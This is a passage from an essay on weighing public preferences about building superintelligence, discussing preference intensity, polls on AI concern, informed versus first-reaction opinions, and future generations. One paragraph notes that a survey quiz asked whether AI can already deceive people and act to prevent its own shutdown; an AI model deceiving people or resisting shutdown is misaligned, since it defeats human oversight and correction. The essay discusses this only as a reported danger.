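A head count gives a passing opinion the same weight as a lifelong ambition. Suppose that, out of a hundred people, one would give ten years' income to help bring about a very good future, while 64 would each give a week's income to stop superintelligence. The one person would give about 520 weeks' income, and the 64 would give 64 weeks' income in total. If preferences should be weighted by how strongly people hold them, the one person's preference should prevail.

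But people can have a lot at stake in something they rarely think about. Someone who would pay only a week's income to stop superintelligence could still die if it goes wrong. Strong feelings about AI also seem more common among its critics. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 34% of voters were "mostly concerned" about AI and only 5% were "mostly excited". These answers don't measure how much anyone would sacrifice, but they give little support to the idea that a minority is passionately in favor of AI while the public is only mildly worried.

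### First reactions and informed opinions

Bryson Gillette tested survey respondents on what present AI systems can do. Among those with high scores, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. In both groups, 55% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to proceed. Developers might argue that people would want superintelligence if they understood it, but the survey gives no sign of this, or that learning more about AI reveals a wish for immortality.

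However, the test asked whether AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so people who had heard about these dangers scored higher. Practical experience, by contrast, was associated with more support for unrestricted development. Of the respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported it, as did 39% of daily users of AI tools. AI workers may understand the technology better, but many also have jobs that depend on it.

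People can also know what AI can do without knowing whether they want to live for a thousand years. Respondents had only a short description, and some might change their minds after months of discussion. This is a reason to give people more time to think, which delaying takeoff would do.

### People who are not yet born

Pollsters cannot survey future generations. People who will be born regardless of what happens with AI might want it more than their grandparents did. As in the option-value argument, a pause they could end would give them more say than a permanent ban or an immediate takeoff.

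The happy beings who would exist only after a takeoff have no present hopes to disappoint. An upside-focused person can still hope that they will come to exist, but she can't claim that most people share her hope. One of Bostrom's readers cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked in a simple way did not find human extinction uniquely bad. They probably would have if they had given much thought to all the lives that extinction would prevent.
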